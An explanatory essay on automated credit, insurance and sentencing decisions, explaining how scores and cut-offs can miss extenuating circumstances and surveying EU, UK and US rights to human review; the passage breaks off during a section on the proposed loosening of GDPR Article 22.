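# Human appeal against automated decisions in credit, insurance and sentencing, and whether automated systems miss extenuating circumstances

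## How credit, insurance and sentencing decisions are automated, and how they can be challenged

An automated decision is one that software makes, either alone or with a person who normally follows its output. Banks grant and refuse loans this way, insurers price policies and settle claims, and brokers decide which customers may trade risky products such as options. In criminal courts, software estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend, and a judge weighs the estimate when choosing a sentence. In a growing number of places, the law lets the person affected ask for a human appeal, in which someone with the power to change the decision reviews the case and hears their side. Supporters of appeals often argue that software overlooks extenuating circumstances, which are true facts about a person's situation that should make the decision more favourable than the standard record suggests.

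Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. Two years ago the man she then lived with pressed her into borrowing in her own name, kept the money and hid the lender's letters. The payments stopped and the lender reported a default. She has since left him, discovered the debt and, last month, paid it off. Her bank's software refuses the car loan within seconds. Every entry in her credit file is accurate, but the file doesn't show why she borrowed or why the payments stopped.

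Many people are in this hypothetical woman's position. Debt charities call this kind of abuse coerced debt. StepChange's *Half of victim-survivors of coerced debt have experienced a negative impact* (2026) reports polling of UK adults in which about half of those who had experienced it had a damaged credit record as a result. An article on the same research, Financial Reporter's *A third of coerced debt victims subsequently declined for a financial product*, puts the number of victims at around 1.6 million, or 3% of UK adults. Some 35% of them said that credit-rating problems had kept them from getting at least one product or service, which could be a loan, a phone contract, a tenancy or a job. These figures are self-reported. They do not separate refusals by software from refusals by staff, or show how many lenders would have agreed had they known about the abuse.

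### Credit scores and cut-offs

A credit score is a type of risk score, a number that estimates how likely someone is to default, make an insurance claim or reoffend, based on the records of similar people. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its manual for bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, describes how lenders build one. The modeller gathers a sample of old accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, plus about 750 applicants whom the bank turned down. The modeller has to infer how the rejected applicants would have behaved. For ordinary borrowers, "badly" usually means a payment 90 days late, a written-off debt or something similar. Statistical analysis then reduces the recorded characteristics, sometimes hundreds of them, to a short list that best separates good accounts from bad, such as past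 repayment, current debts, time at the present address and time with the present employer. An applicant gets points for each characteristic on the list, and the total is the score. The best-known American scores, FICO scores, mostly run from 300 to 850 and rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind within 24 months.

Most lenders and bureaus keep their points secret, but SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, publishes its own. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. The bureau now adds up points on twelve published criteria to reach a score between 100 and 999. On the criterion for payment defaults, it awards 264 points to a person with none, 100 to a person who has just settled one, 135 once a year has passed since settlement and 152 after two years.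 While a default remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and only notifies the company that asked. A month after paying, the woman in the example would score 164 points lower than an applicant with the same file and no default. The points depend on whether a default exists, whether the debtor has paid it and how long ago, and the reason for the default does not affect them.

To turn a score into a decision, the lender sets a cut-off and gives credit only to applicants who score at or above it. The choice of cut-off is commercial, because a lower one brings in more customers but also more losses. Suppose a lender earns €400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €4,000 on one that goes bad. If *p* is the probability of default, the average profit per loan is 400 × (1 − *p*) − 4,000 × *p*, which is above zero only when *p* is below 400/4,400, or about 9%. If 15 in every 100 people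 with the woman's score default, the lender would lose money on the group, so it turns them all away, including the 85 who would have repaid. She may well be one of the 85, but the lender cannot tell unless some recorded fact sets her apart.

Lenders often refer an application to an underwriter, an employee who assesses it by hand, instead of approving or refusing it automatically. The FDIC notes that some banks refer applications whose scores fall in a band around the cut-off. Others combine a credit bureau score with a score from the application form, and treat people who pass on one and fail on the other as a grey area. Oracle's lending software automatically rejects applications that fail the initial screening rules. It queues those marked for manual review, and an underwriter then checks the applicant's details, the bureau data and the ratio of debt to income. *Loan Origination Automation*,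 by the company that created the FICO score, promotes the same division of work, in which software handles straightforward applications from end to end and underwriters see those that need judgment. But whether a case counts as straightforward depends on the recorded data, so if the woman's file clearly fails on that data, no underwriter sees it.

An employee can also override the score by deciding against its recommendation. The FDIC points out that an override brings in information the scoring system does not consider, which is what the woman needs. But the agency expects banks to use overrides "with considerable caution". A bank that makes many exceptions has in effect no cut-off, and it can no longer measure whether its scores work. Bank staff therefore have a legitimate reason to let a refusal stand, even when they have the time and sympathy to reconsider it.

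### Insurance scores, claims rules and prior authorization

Car and home insurers in the United States often calculate an insurance score from selected items in the customer's credit report. Modellers test those items against past insurance claims and profits, so the score predicts what the customer will cost the insurer. A person who has always paid her debts can still score poorly. Insurers use the score to decide whether to offer cover and, in part, what to charge. Hawaii bans the use of credit information in personal car insurance. In states that allow it, the default that lost the woman her loan could also raise the price of insuring the car.

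When a customer makes a claim, other software compares it with a list of rules. It checks whether the policy was in force on the day and covers this kind of loss, whether the amount is within the limit, and whether the same bill has come in before. Simple claims that pass can go straight to payment. If a claim fails, the insurer may send it to a claims handler or refuse it at once, for example because the policy lapsed after a premium went unpaid. A rule like this applies in the same way whether the customer forgot to pay or was unconscious in hospital.

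Health insurers, especially American ones, also decide before some treatments whether they will pay, a process called prior authorization. The doctor's office sends codes for the diagnosis and proposed treatment, usually with clinical notes. Software checks the request against the insurer's criteria, which might require, for example, that the patient has already tried a cheaper drug. If the request meets the criteria, it can be approved immediately. Otherwise, it typically goes to a nurse and then to a physician working for the insurer, who may also see a software recommendation. A patient who cannot take the cheaper drug because of a past allergic reaction depends on someone noticing the reaction in the notes.

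### Risk scores in sentencing

In sentencing, by contrast, a judge makes the decision and normally uses the software only as advice. In many American states, a probation officer prepares a report on the offender before the hearing and enters answers into a risk assessment tool. The answers usually cover past arrests, convictions and current age, and some tools also include work, schooling, drug use and family ties. The tool weights the answers and adds them up, much as a credit scorecard does, then places the total in a band such as low, medium or high. The band is based on what happened to earlier offenders with similar answers. If 60 in 100 of them returned to court within three years, the offender's score corresponds to that rate, even if his own chance of returning is different.

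The judge reads the score alongside the rest of the report, hears the prosecution and the defence, and chooses a sentence within the limits of the law. The defence can raise extenuating circumstances, legally called mitigating factors, such as that the offender acted under threat or has cared for a disabled parent since the offence. So a defendant can speak to a human decision-maker before the decision, which the woman at the bank could not do. However, the judge may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it should be questioned, and may give a "high" label so much weight that they discount the mitigating factors.

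### How much software decides alone

There is no reliable count of how many of these decisions software makes without a person. *The State of Digital Lending Readiness* (2024), which PYMNTS produced with a technology vendor, reports that 70% of the financial institutions surveyed described their consumer lending as mostly automated, and about a third said the same of their lending to small businesses. That description could fit a bank where software collects the documents and an employee still makes the decision. International Finance, a business magazine, quotes UK data showing that about 55% of AI applications involve some automated decision-making and only around 2% are fully autonomous. An "application" here is a use of AI, which may process a dozen loan requests or a million. Neither set of figures gives the share of refused borrowers whose case no person looked at.

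Catherine Collins heads Credit Review, an Irish service for businesses that banks have turned down. In The Phoenix's *Struggling to make a business loan repayment?* (2026), she warned that banks are automating more of their decisions, and that missed payments or restructured loans on the national credit register may lead to an automatic refusal.

Whether a credit score is advice or a decision is disputed. SCHUFA maintains that its score is only an aid and that each lender makes its own decision, using facts the bureau does not hold, such as income and occupation. But according to vzbv, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the law treats a score as an automated decision when it is decisive for whether a customer gets a contract.

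### What a refused applicant can ask for

Public debate tends to run together several remedies that would do very different things for the woman in the example.

She might begin by asking for an explanation of the decision. Cohen reports in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* that American lenders must give the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them, and that it is not enough to say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. A good explanation would name the default, so she would know which fact to contest, but the explanation alone would not get her the loan.

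Correcting wrong data would not help her either, because her entries are true. Correction is a powerful remedy for someone whose file contains a stranger's debt. In a 2026 answer to the Bundestag, the German government cited it, together with the deletion of unlawful entries, as the protection that existing law provides. In one complaint that vzbv collected, a customer who disagreed with his score asked SCHUFA to review it. By his account, the bureau replied that the score was correct and could not be changed. The federation chose striking cases and draws no conclusion about how common they are, but the exchange illustrates the limit of correction, since a score can be correct under the scoring rules and still leave out important circumstances.

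Computer scientists have developed another idea, algorithmic recourse, which means a change a person could make to herself or her finances to get a better result next time. A recourse tool might show that the woman would pass if she cleared her credit card balance or asked for a smaller loan. On SCHUFA's default criterion she can only wait, gaining 35 points after one year and another 17 after two. This information is useful, but it is based on the assumption that the refusal was right and that she is the one who should adjust.

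Human oversight, in which staff supervise a system before or during its decisions, happens whether or not anyone complains. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes oversight from an appeal. It uses "human involvement" for the part people play while a decision is being made and "human intervention" for a review that the affected person requests afterwards. Spot checks do not count as intervention because the affected person does not request them. An employee who spot-checked the woman's refusal would open the same file, find the same default and probably agree with the software.

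Oversight could do more if the credit file included the borrower's own explanation. The Phoenix explains that borrowers on Ireland's credit register can attach a statement of up to 200 words, for instance to say that arrears had exceptional causes outside their control. The statement helps only if somebody reads it. The Centre for Responsible Credit wants credit files to include the borrower's side routinely. It accepts that this suits a delayed benefit payment or a short illness better than financial abuse, which a victim may not want to describe to every future lender.

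A human appeal lets her present the missing fact to someone who can act on it. She could send the bank a police report, a letter from a support organisation, or statements showing that the money went straight to her former partner. Under the ICO guidance, the reviewer should have authority to change the decision, suitable training, and access to the data the system used, and should consider any new evidence she supplies. The bank must normally act on her request within a month. It might then approve the loan, offer a smaller one, or refuse again for a reason unrelated to the default, such as her income being too low.

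Some reviews called appeals are more limited. Credit Review independently examines refused business loan applications and recommends that the bank lend if it finds the proposal sound, but the bank makes the final decision. Someone refused a loan for a private car cannot apply.

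## What an extenuating circumstance is, and how a system can miss one

A reviewer who hears the woman's story still has to decide whether it should change the decision. Many facts explain a default without giving the bank a reason to lend, and an offender may be just as dangerous despite a fact that excuses him. Calling a circumstance extenuating means claiming that it should make the decision more favourable, so the reviewer needs a standard for judging when it should.

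In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that laws are general, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. The lawmaker therefore writes down what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blamed neither the law nor the lawmaker for this, because the error comes from the variety of human affairs. When a rule handles a case badly, equity corrects the rule by supplying "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". He compared equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

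Equity in this sense is narrower than mercy, because the exception has to serve the purpose of the rule. A bank sets a cut-off to avoid loans that lose money. Under Aristotle's test, a borrower who misses the cut-off should get an exception if the bank would have approved her had it thought of a case like hers when it wrote the rule. Some rule-makers try to write such exceptions into the rules in advance, as in mortgage rules on extenuating events and American insurance laws on "extraordinary life circumstances".

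The test leaves out many people whom the rule treats badly. In the earlier example, the bank was wrong about 85 of every 100 applicants it refused, because they would have repaid. But if no known fact distinguishes one of them from the other refused applicants, a reviewer has no extenuating circumstance to consider.

### Facts that change the prediction and facts that change the blame

Lenders and criminal courts have different purposes, so different facts count as extenuating for them.

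For a lender, the test is one of probability. Let *R* be the standard record and *F* an additional fact. *F* is extenuating if

P(default | *R* and *F*) < P(default | *R*),

that is, if people with the same record and the additional fact default less often than people with that record in general. It changes the decision only if it brings the probability below the lender's cut-off. A default caused by an illness that is now over is the standard example. The cause has gone, so the default is weaker evidence of what the borrower will do next. Sympathy doesn't enter into it: a large inheritance last month could pass the same test, although it excuses nothing.

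Blame concerns what a person deserves for something already done. A man who drove a getaway car because a gang threatened his daughter deserves less punishment than a willing driver. But if the gang still knows where he lives, he may be just as likely to do it again.

A lender cannot assume that a borrower with a good excuse for a missed payment is a low risk. American lenders can put a "disaster flag" on the account of a customer affected by a disaster such as a hurricane, and some 68 million people had such a flag on their credit report between 2015 and 2024. Guttman-Kenney (2025), in *Credit Reporting Relief from Natural Disasters*, examined a 10% sample of American credit files and found that a missed payment with a flag signalled slightly higher risk than one without. This does not mean that disasters make borrowers riskier, because lenders choose which accounts to flag, and flagged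 customers owed more on average than unflagged people in the same areas.

A lender or a government might still forgive blameless defaults out of fairness. Guttman-Kenney estimates that hiding every missed payment that occurs during a natural disaster would make credit scores 0.1% to 0.5% worse at ranking future defaulters as riskier than other borrowers. People with hidden defaults would pay lower interest, and other borrowers would bear the cost.

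Youth is a harder case. Courts often treat young offenders as less blameworthy because they are impulsive and easily led, but those traits also make them more likely to offend again. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) found that age alone explained almost 60% of the variation in violence scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. Criminal history explained substantially less. The paper describes two hypothetical defendants who could well receive the same score. James is 18 and charged with marijuana possession, with another such charge pending and one missed court date. Carl is 40 and charged with aggravated assault, with convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine.

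That score might be a fair estimate of the risk each man poses. But Stevenson and Slobogin worry that a judge may take "high risk" as a comment on character, and so punish James more severely because of something that should count in his favour. Their 60% figure describes differences between scores, not how much judges add to anyone's sentence.

A deprived childhood can work the same way. In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Texas murderer who had an intellectual disability and had been abused as a child. The Court called this history a "two-edged sword", since it might reduce his blame while suggesting that he would be dangerous in future. The jury had to answer three questions: whether he had killed deliberately, whether he was likely to be violent again, and whether he had reacted unreasonably to any provocation. A juror who thought him less to blame than other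 murderers could not express that through the answers. On the question about future violence, his disability could only count against him. The Court sent the case back for a new sentence.

People disagree about both what addiction predicts and how it affects blame. Stevenson and Slobogin note that risk assessment usually treats substance abuse as a significant risk factor, while its effect on blame depends on how much control the sentencer thinks the offender had. A borrower who defaulted while addicted but has been sober for five years resembles someone who has recovered from an illness, while one who stopped last month has the same excuse but a much less certain future. It is therefore better to ask about both prediction and blame for every fact than to sort facts into those that matter for one and those that matter for the other.

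### A score that is right on average

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants with one past default each, and 20% of such people default again. For 5% of them, the past default followed a single illness, and only 6% of this group default again. The rate *r* for everyone else then follows from the average:

0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × *r* = 20%, so *r* ≈ 20.7%.

| Cause of the past default | Applicants | Default again | Rate |
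|---|---|---|---|
| A single illness | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| Anything else | 950 | 197 | 20.7% |
| All causes | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The lender's cut-off is a 10% risk of default. Its score does not account for the cause of a past default, so it puts all 1,000 applicants at 20% and the lender refuses them all. By the lender's own standard, refusal is right for 950 of them but wrong for the other 50, whose risk is well under the cut-off. Of those 50, 47 would repay.

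The mistake also costs the lender money. If it earns €400 on a good loan and loses €3,600 on a bad one, it breaks even when 10% of loans go bad. Lending to the 50 would earn 47 × €400 and lose 3 × €3,600, for a profit of €8,000.

An ordinary check of the score would not reveal the problem. The score predicts 200 defaults among the 1,000, and 200 would have defaulted if the lender had accepted them all. A modeller would also gain little overall accuracy by separating out the 50, because the estimate for everyone else would move by less than one percentage point.

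The 20% and the 6% are both rates for groups. Learning about the illness places the borrower in a smaller group whose members resemble her more closely in a way that matters, and a further fact, such as a relapse, could move her again. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in the 1940s to treating a group's rate as an individual's chance. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. His objection applies equally to the 20% and the 6%.

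The gap between 6% and 20.7% is invented, and the nearest real evidence points to smaller differences. *Medical Debt and Credit Scores* (2014), by Kenneth Brevoort and Michelle Kambara of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, examined people with debts that creditors had passed to collection agencies. Those whose collections were mostly medical fell behind on later payments about as often as people with credit scores 10 points higher. For those who had paid most of their medical collections, the difference was about 20 points. These differences are modest, since credit score scales cover several hundred points.

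More recent work finds that medical debt adds even less to predictions of default. In *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical models with and without medical debts, and the two predicted default almost equally well. They also compared people just below and just above the $500 threshold under which American credit bureaus deleted medical collections in 2023. They found no detectable benefit from deletion and could rule out an average rise in credit scores of more than about 5.5 points.

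Neither study separates out people like the 50. An unpaid hospital bill may belong to someone who broke an arm or to someone with a worsening chronic disease, and the two look the same in a credit file. A model's overall performance can also stay almost the same while its estimates for a small group improve greatly, as the worked example shows. How much less often recovered borrowers default is therefore still unknown.

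### Four ways to miss a fact

A system can miss an extenuating circumstance because nobody recorded it. After Hurricane Harvey struck Texas in 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that nearly 40% of people in Greater Houston with a credit report received the disaster code on at least one account. Many of the rest may have suffered no loss, but lenders decide whether to add the code, so a flooded household's file may show a missed payment and no mention of the flood. Even a better model cannot take the flood into account unless someone collects that information or the borrower supplies it.

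In other cases the fact is in the file but the model doesn't use it. FICO scores ignore the disaster flag, while VantageScore, a competing credit score, disregards missed payments on a flagged account while the flag remains. Using a different model therefore fixes the omission, at least in the score. But Guttman-Kenney found that people's access to new credit got worse after a lender flagged them, possibly because some other lenders took the flag as a bad sign.

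American credit reports, like Ireland's register, have room for the borrower's explanation, but an explanation is harder to turn into points on a score than a code is. According to *Consumer Statement*, a guide from the credit bureau Equifax, a borrower's statement of up to 100 words will most likely not affect the score. Penry's case involved no software, but the problem was similar. His jurors heard about his childhood and then had to fill in a form that had no place for it.

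A model can also count a fact but give it only the average weight for facts of its kind. FICO 8, which Duarte and colleagues describe as the most widely used FICO model in the period they studied, combines medical and other collections into one total, so a hospital bill in collections lowers the score by the amount appropriate for an average collection. In the journal version of their study, Brevoort and Kambara conclude that this penalises some consumers too heavily. A better model can help. FICO 9 and VantageScore 4.0 gave medical collections less weight than others, and VantageScore stopped counting them entirely in January 2023. Treating medical collections separately required better data as well as better statistics, because early credit bureau records did not show which collections were medical.

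Finally, a rule may forbid a system to consider the fact. American law generally prohibits lenders from obtaining or using medical information to decide whether someone qualifies for credit. The *Fair Credit Reporting Medical Information Regulations* (2005), issued jointly by five federal financial regulators, create exceptions. Under one of them, in the CFPB's rules, a lender may use medical information of a kind that is routine in credit decisions, such as a hospital debt, if it treats the debt no less favourably than a comparable non-medical one. But as National Mortgage Professional's *Requesting Medical Information* explains, this exception does not allow the lender to consider the borrower's condition, treatment or prognosis. The restriction protects applicants whose prognosis is poor, but it also prevents the lender from considering the good prognosis of someone who has recovered,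 unless another exception applies, such as the one for information used at the borrower's request.

A legal bar on considering a circumstance remains even if the model is improved or replaced with a person. The Supreme Court's opinion in Penry's case describes *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), in which a judge sentencing a young man to death heard about his violent father and emotional disturbance, but believed the law did not allow him to consider them. The Supreme Court held that he had to consider them. A bank employee who reviews a refusal under the same rules as the software may also be unable to act on what the borrower says.

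### The broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a fact that a formula misses. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits predicts that he will very likely go to the cinema tonight. Then someone reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction, even if the formula is excellent on ordinary evenings.

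The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, and the same problem arises in credit. A scorecard might be built from 2,000 old accounts, as in the FDIC's manual. If a tenth of those customers had one past default, and 5% of that tenth had defaulted after a single illness, the modeller would have only ten such people to learn from. At a default rate of 6%, most likely none or one of them would default again, which is far too few to estimate a rate. A bureau with millions of files could do better for any one cause that it records, but there will always be rarer causes. A person can recognise that an unusual fact matters without having seen hundreds of earlier cases.

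Meehl drew a cautious conclusion from this example because he thought people too often believe they have found such an exception. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles whether the professor will go out. Most explanations for a default are less decisive. A borrower may truthfully say that a divorce caused her default, but divorce may be just as common among borrowers who default again as among those who don't.

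The evidence on expert judgment supports his caution. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, by Pollock, describes one of the book's early comparisons, on the first-term grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk made the statistical predictions by putting two numbers per student into an equation. Counsellors who had also interviewed the students did no better overall. Pollock reports that of 136 later studies comparing formulas with informal expert judgment, no more than 5% favoured the experts. These studies measure accuracy across all cases, so experts may still have done well on the few true exceptions. If they did, they usually lost that advantage by making exceptions where none existed.

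In the worked example, a reviewer has little room for error. Lending to all 50 people who had been ill earns €8,000. If the reviewer also wrongly believes that some of the other 950 had been ill, and these borrowers default at the usual 20.7%, each of their loans loses about €430 on average. Just 19 such loans, 2% of the 950, would leave the lender slightly worse off than if it had refused everyone. To keep mistakes that rare, the reviewer would probably have to insist on evidence such as dated hospital letters, and would then turn away some of the 50 because they no longer have them.

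## Laws that give people a human review

Banks and insurers have no general duty to reconsider a refusal when a customer has more to say, so a borrower's hospital letters may go unread unless a law requires someone to look at them. Lawmakers have created such a duty for decisions that software makes or shapes. France was first, with a 1978 data protection law that barred decisions about people's behaviour based solely on an automated profile, and the EU adopted a similar rule in 1995. The laws now in force or about to apply differ most in what triggers them, and a person whose case falls just outside the trigger may have no right to a review.

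| Law | Trigger | Can the person add facts? | Reviewer and power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 (EU) | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Yes | Someone at the company; the article does not spell out their power | In force since 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (EU) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | Yes | The lender, which reviews the assessment and the decision | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
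| AI Act (EU) | AI that scores credit or prices life and health insurance | No | Staff who can override the system; no appeal | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes | Someone at the company | In force since February 2026 |
| Federal credit law (US) | Any refusal of credit | Only to dispute errors | None | In force |
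| Privacy regulations (California) | A significant decision without real human involvement | Yes, if the business offers an appeal | A person who can overturn the decision | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | An adverse decision that software materially influenced | They can correct wrong data | A person, where commercially reasonable | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| HB 2175 (Arizona) | A health insurer's plan to deny care on medical grounds | No | A medical director, before the denial | In force since July 2026 |

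### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Companies can automate such decisions only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. A bank that refuses a car loan within seconds will normally rely on the contract. It must then let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. It must also tell her that it automates such decisions and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

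Article 22 does not define human intervention, but guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 fill some of the gap. They call for a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. They also warn companies against inventing human involvement to avoid the article. A lender's refusals still fall under Article 22 if an employee merely clicks "confirm" on each one, although an applicant would struggle to find that out.

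In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on another way around the article in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as trade secrets, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The lender did not know how the score worked, so the applicant could not get a full explanation from either company.

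The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in people's protection. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company that automates a decision without a valid exception breaches it even if nobody has objected.

The ruling puts a duty on the bureau, but a reviewer there can do only part of what a refused borrower needs. A SCHUFA employee could confirm that the woman in the earlier example has the right number of points for her settled default, or perhaps decide that the rules should not apply to her, but could not grant the loan. A bank employee could grant it, but only by departing from the score. The woman may therefore need both reviews, and her right to the one at SCHUFA depends on how heavily her bank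 relies on the score, which is hard for her to prove.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what "meaningful information" means, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the agency had automatically assessed her credit as too weak. The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A formula alone would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be. If the agency claimed trade secrecy, it had to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

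An explanation of how different data would have changed the result resembles what computer scientists produce for algorithmic recourse. But the Court had a different purpose, since it tied the right to information to the right to contest the decision.

### Consumer credit: a wider right with limits on the evidence

The EU's newest right to human review, in Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit, applies to many more borrowers than Article 22. It covers any assessment of a consumer's ability to repay that "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", even if the decision isn't based solely on that processing. If an underwriter studies a credit score and then refuses the loan, the applicant may have no claim under Article 22, but she can ask for a review under the directive. Few lenders assess anyone without a score or a database check, so the right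 should reach most people who apply for loans the directive covers. These include most unsecured consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and explain how to contest the decision. The applicant can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, so there is no record yet of how many applicants use them or how many decisions change.

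Other parts of Article 18 affect what the reviewer can do with a good explanation. An assessment may not rest exclusively on credit history, so a bank that refused the woman in the example only because of her old default would be in breach. But the lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. It cannot approve an unaffordable loan just because the applicant was blameless, so her explanation must change the prediction of whether she will repay.

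The most awkward rule is that lenders must not assess borrowers using special categories of data under the GDPR, which include health data. A borrower whose single default followed a stay in hospital has the right to express her point of view, which would mean telling the reviewer that she was ill. Article 18 contains no guidance on how the reviewer should take that into account without using health data. A cautious lender might accept evidence that her income stopped and has since recovered, but leave out the reason. That would show that she can pay now, but not that her income stopped because of illness, which distinguishes her from other borrowers whose income once dipped.

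The directive also has the lender carry out the review and sets no qualifications for the reviewer. Separate EU rules on financial contracts made at a distance give online customers a right to human intervention when a firm uses automated tools to explain its products.

### The AI Act: oversight and explanation

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used to evaluate people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The high-risk list does not include car insurance, home insurance or the handling of claims.

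Under the EU AI Act, a bank or insurer that uses a high-risk system will have to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to supervise it. The system's design must let them disregard or reverse its output. The company must tell the people affected that it uses such a system. Under Article 86, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision can obtain an explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. These rules do not give the person a right to present new facts to a reviewer. The supervisor may never learn that an applicant had cancer at 30 and has been well for 15 years, unless that history is in the data or another law lets the applicant raise it.

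These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but those for credit scoring and insurance now start on 2 December 2027. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked for the delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on the AI part of the package on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June. The Council adopted it on 29 June.

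### Britain permits automation and keeps the review

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act's provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. They let companies automate significant decisions on most of the legal grounds the GDPR recognises, without having to show that the decision is necessary for a contract. Tighter limits remain for health and other sensitive data.

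In return, the company must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder for companies to avoid them with a nominal sign-off. The British regulator's draft guidance, described earlier, sets out what the reviewer should be able to do.

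A borrower refused credit in Britain can no longer argue that the bank should not have left the decision to software at all, though a borrower in Germany still can. The change may matter little to someone with an extenuating circumstance, who wants a person to consider why she defaulted and can still ask for that.

### American credit law: reasons without an appeal

American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether software or a loan officer made the decision. A lender that relied on a credit report must also name the bureau that supplied it and disclose any score it used. The applicant can dispute errors in the report, and the bureau must generally investigate within 30 days. If the report is accurate, federal law gives the applicant no right to have anyone at the lender reconsider. Many lenders will reconsider on their own terms if an applicant calls.

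California has come closer to a right of appeal, though indirectly. In 2025 its privacy regulator adopted rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses such technology must tell people beforehand and normally let them opt out and have the decision made without it. The business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must understand the system's output, consider the information the person supplies and have authority to overturn the decision.

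Many businesses will probably prefer offering an appeal to offering an opt-out, because an opt-out requires a second way of deciding for anyone who asks, including people the software would have approved. Appeals come mainly from people it turned down.

The rules mention lending but will give borrowers limited help, because California's privacy act exempts personal information already covered by a federal financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. This includes most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. A rejected tenant is therefore more likely to benefit than someone refused a car loan. Insurance is not on the list of significant decisions.

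Colorado enacted a more direct right in 2024. SB 24-205 would have let people appeal adverse decisions in fields such as lending and insurance, with human review if technically feasible. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops much of the original's risk management regime but keeps a right to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider an adverse decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. That qualification could matter a great deal for small loans, because an hour of an underwriter's time may cost more than the lender would earn on the loan.

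### Health insurance: sign-off before a denial and appeal after it

Some American states require a clinician to approve a health insurance denial before the insurer issues it. Under Arizona's HB 2175, a medical director must individually review any denial that rests on medical necessity or otherwise calls for medical judgment. The director must exercise independent judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, which would include software. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions on medical necessity for licensed clinicians. It also requires any AI tool involved to base its output on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only on group data. Neither law prevents software from approving care.

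This kind of sign-off is human oversight, so it also protects people who are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. But the medical director works from the file and will probably miss an allergic reaction that the doctor's office left out of the notes.

A health insurance appeal lets the patient add information the insurer lacked. Under federal rules that cover most private health plans, the insurer must explain a denial in writing and give the patient 180 days to appeal. Someone who neither made the original decision nor reports to the person who did must then consider everything the patient submits, including new information. If the insurer still refuses on medical grounds, the patient can take the case to an independent reviewer whose decision binds the insurer. This is the only right in the table that ends with an outsider who can overrule the company. These appeals long predate the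 current concern about AI, and they apply however the insurer reached its decision.

### The dispute over Article 22

While the Consumer Credit Directive was widening the right to review, the Commission proposed loosening the GDPR's rule in November 2025. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Another part of the Digital Omnibus would replace that right with a list of cases in which a company may make such decisions. It would also relax the contract exception by letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

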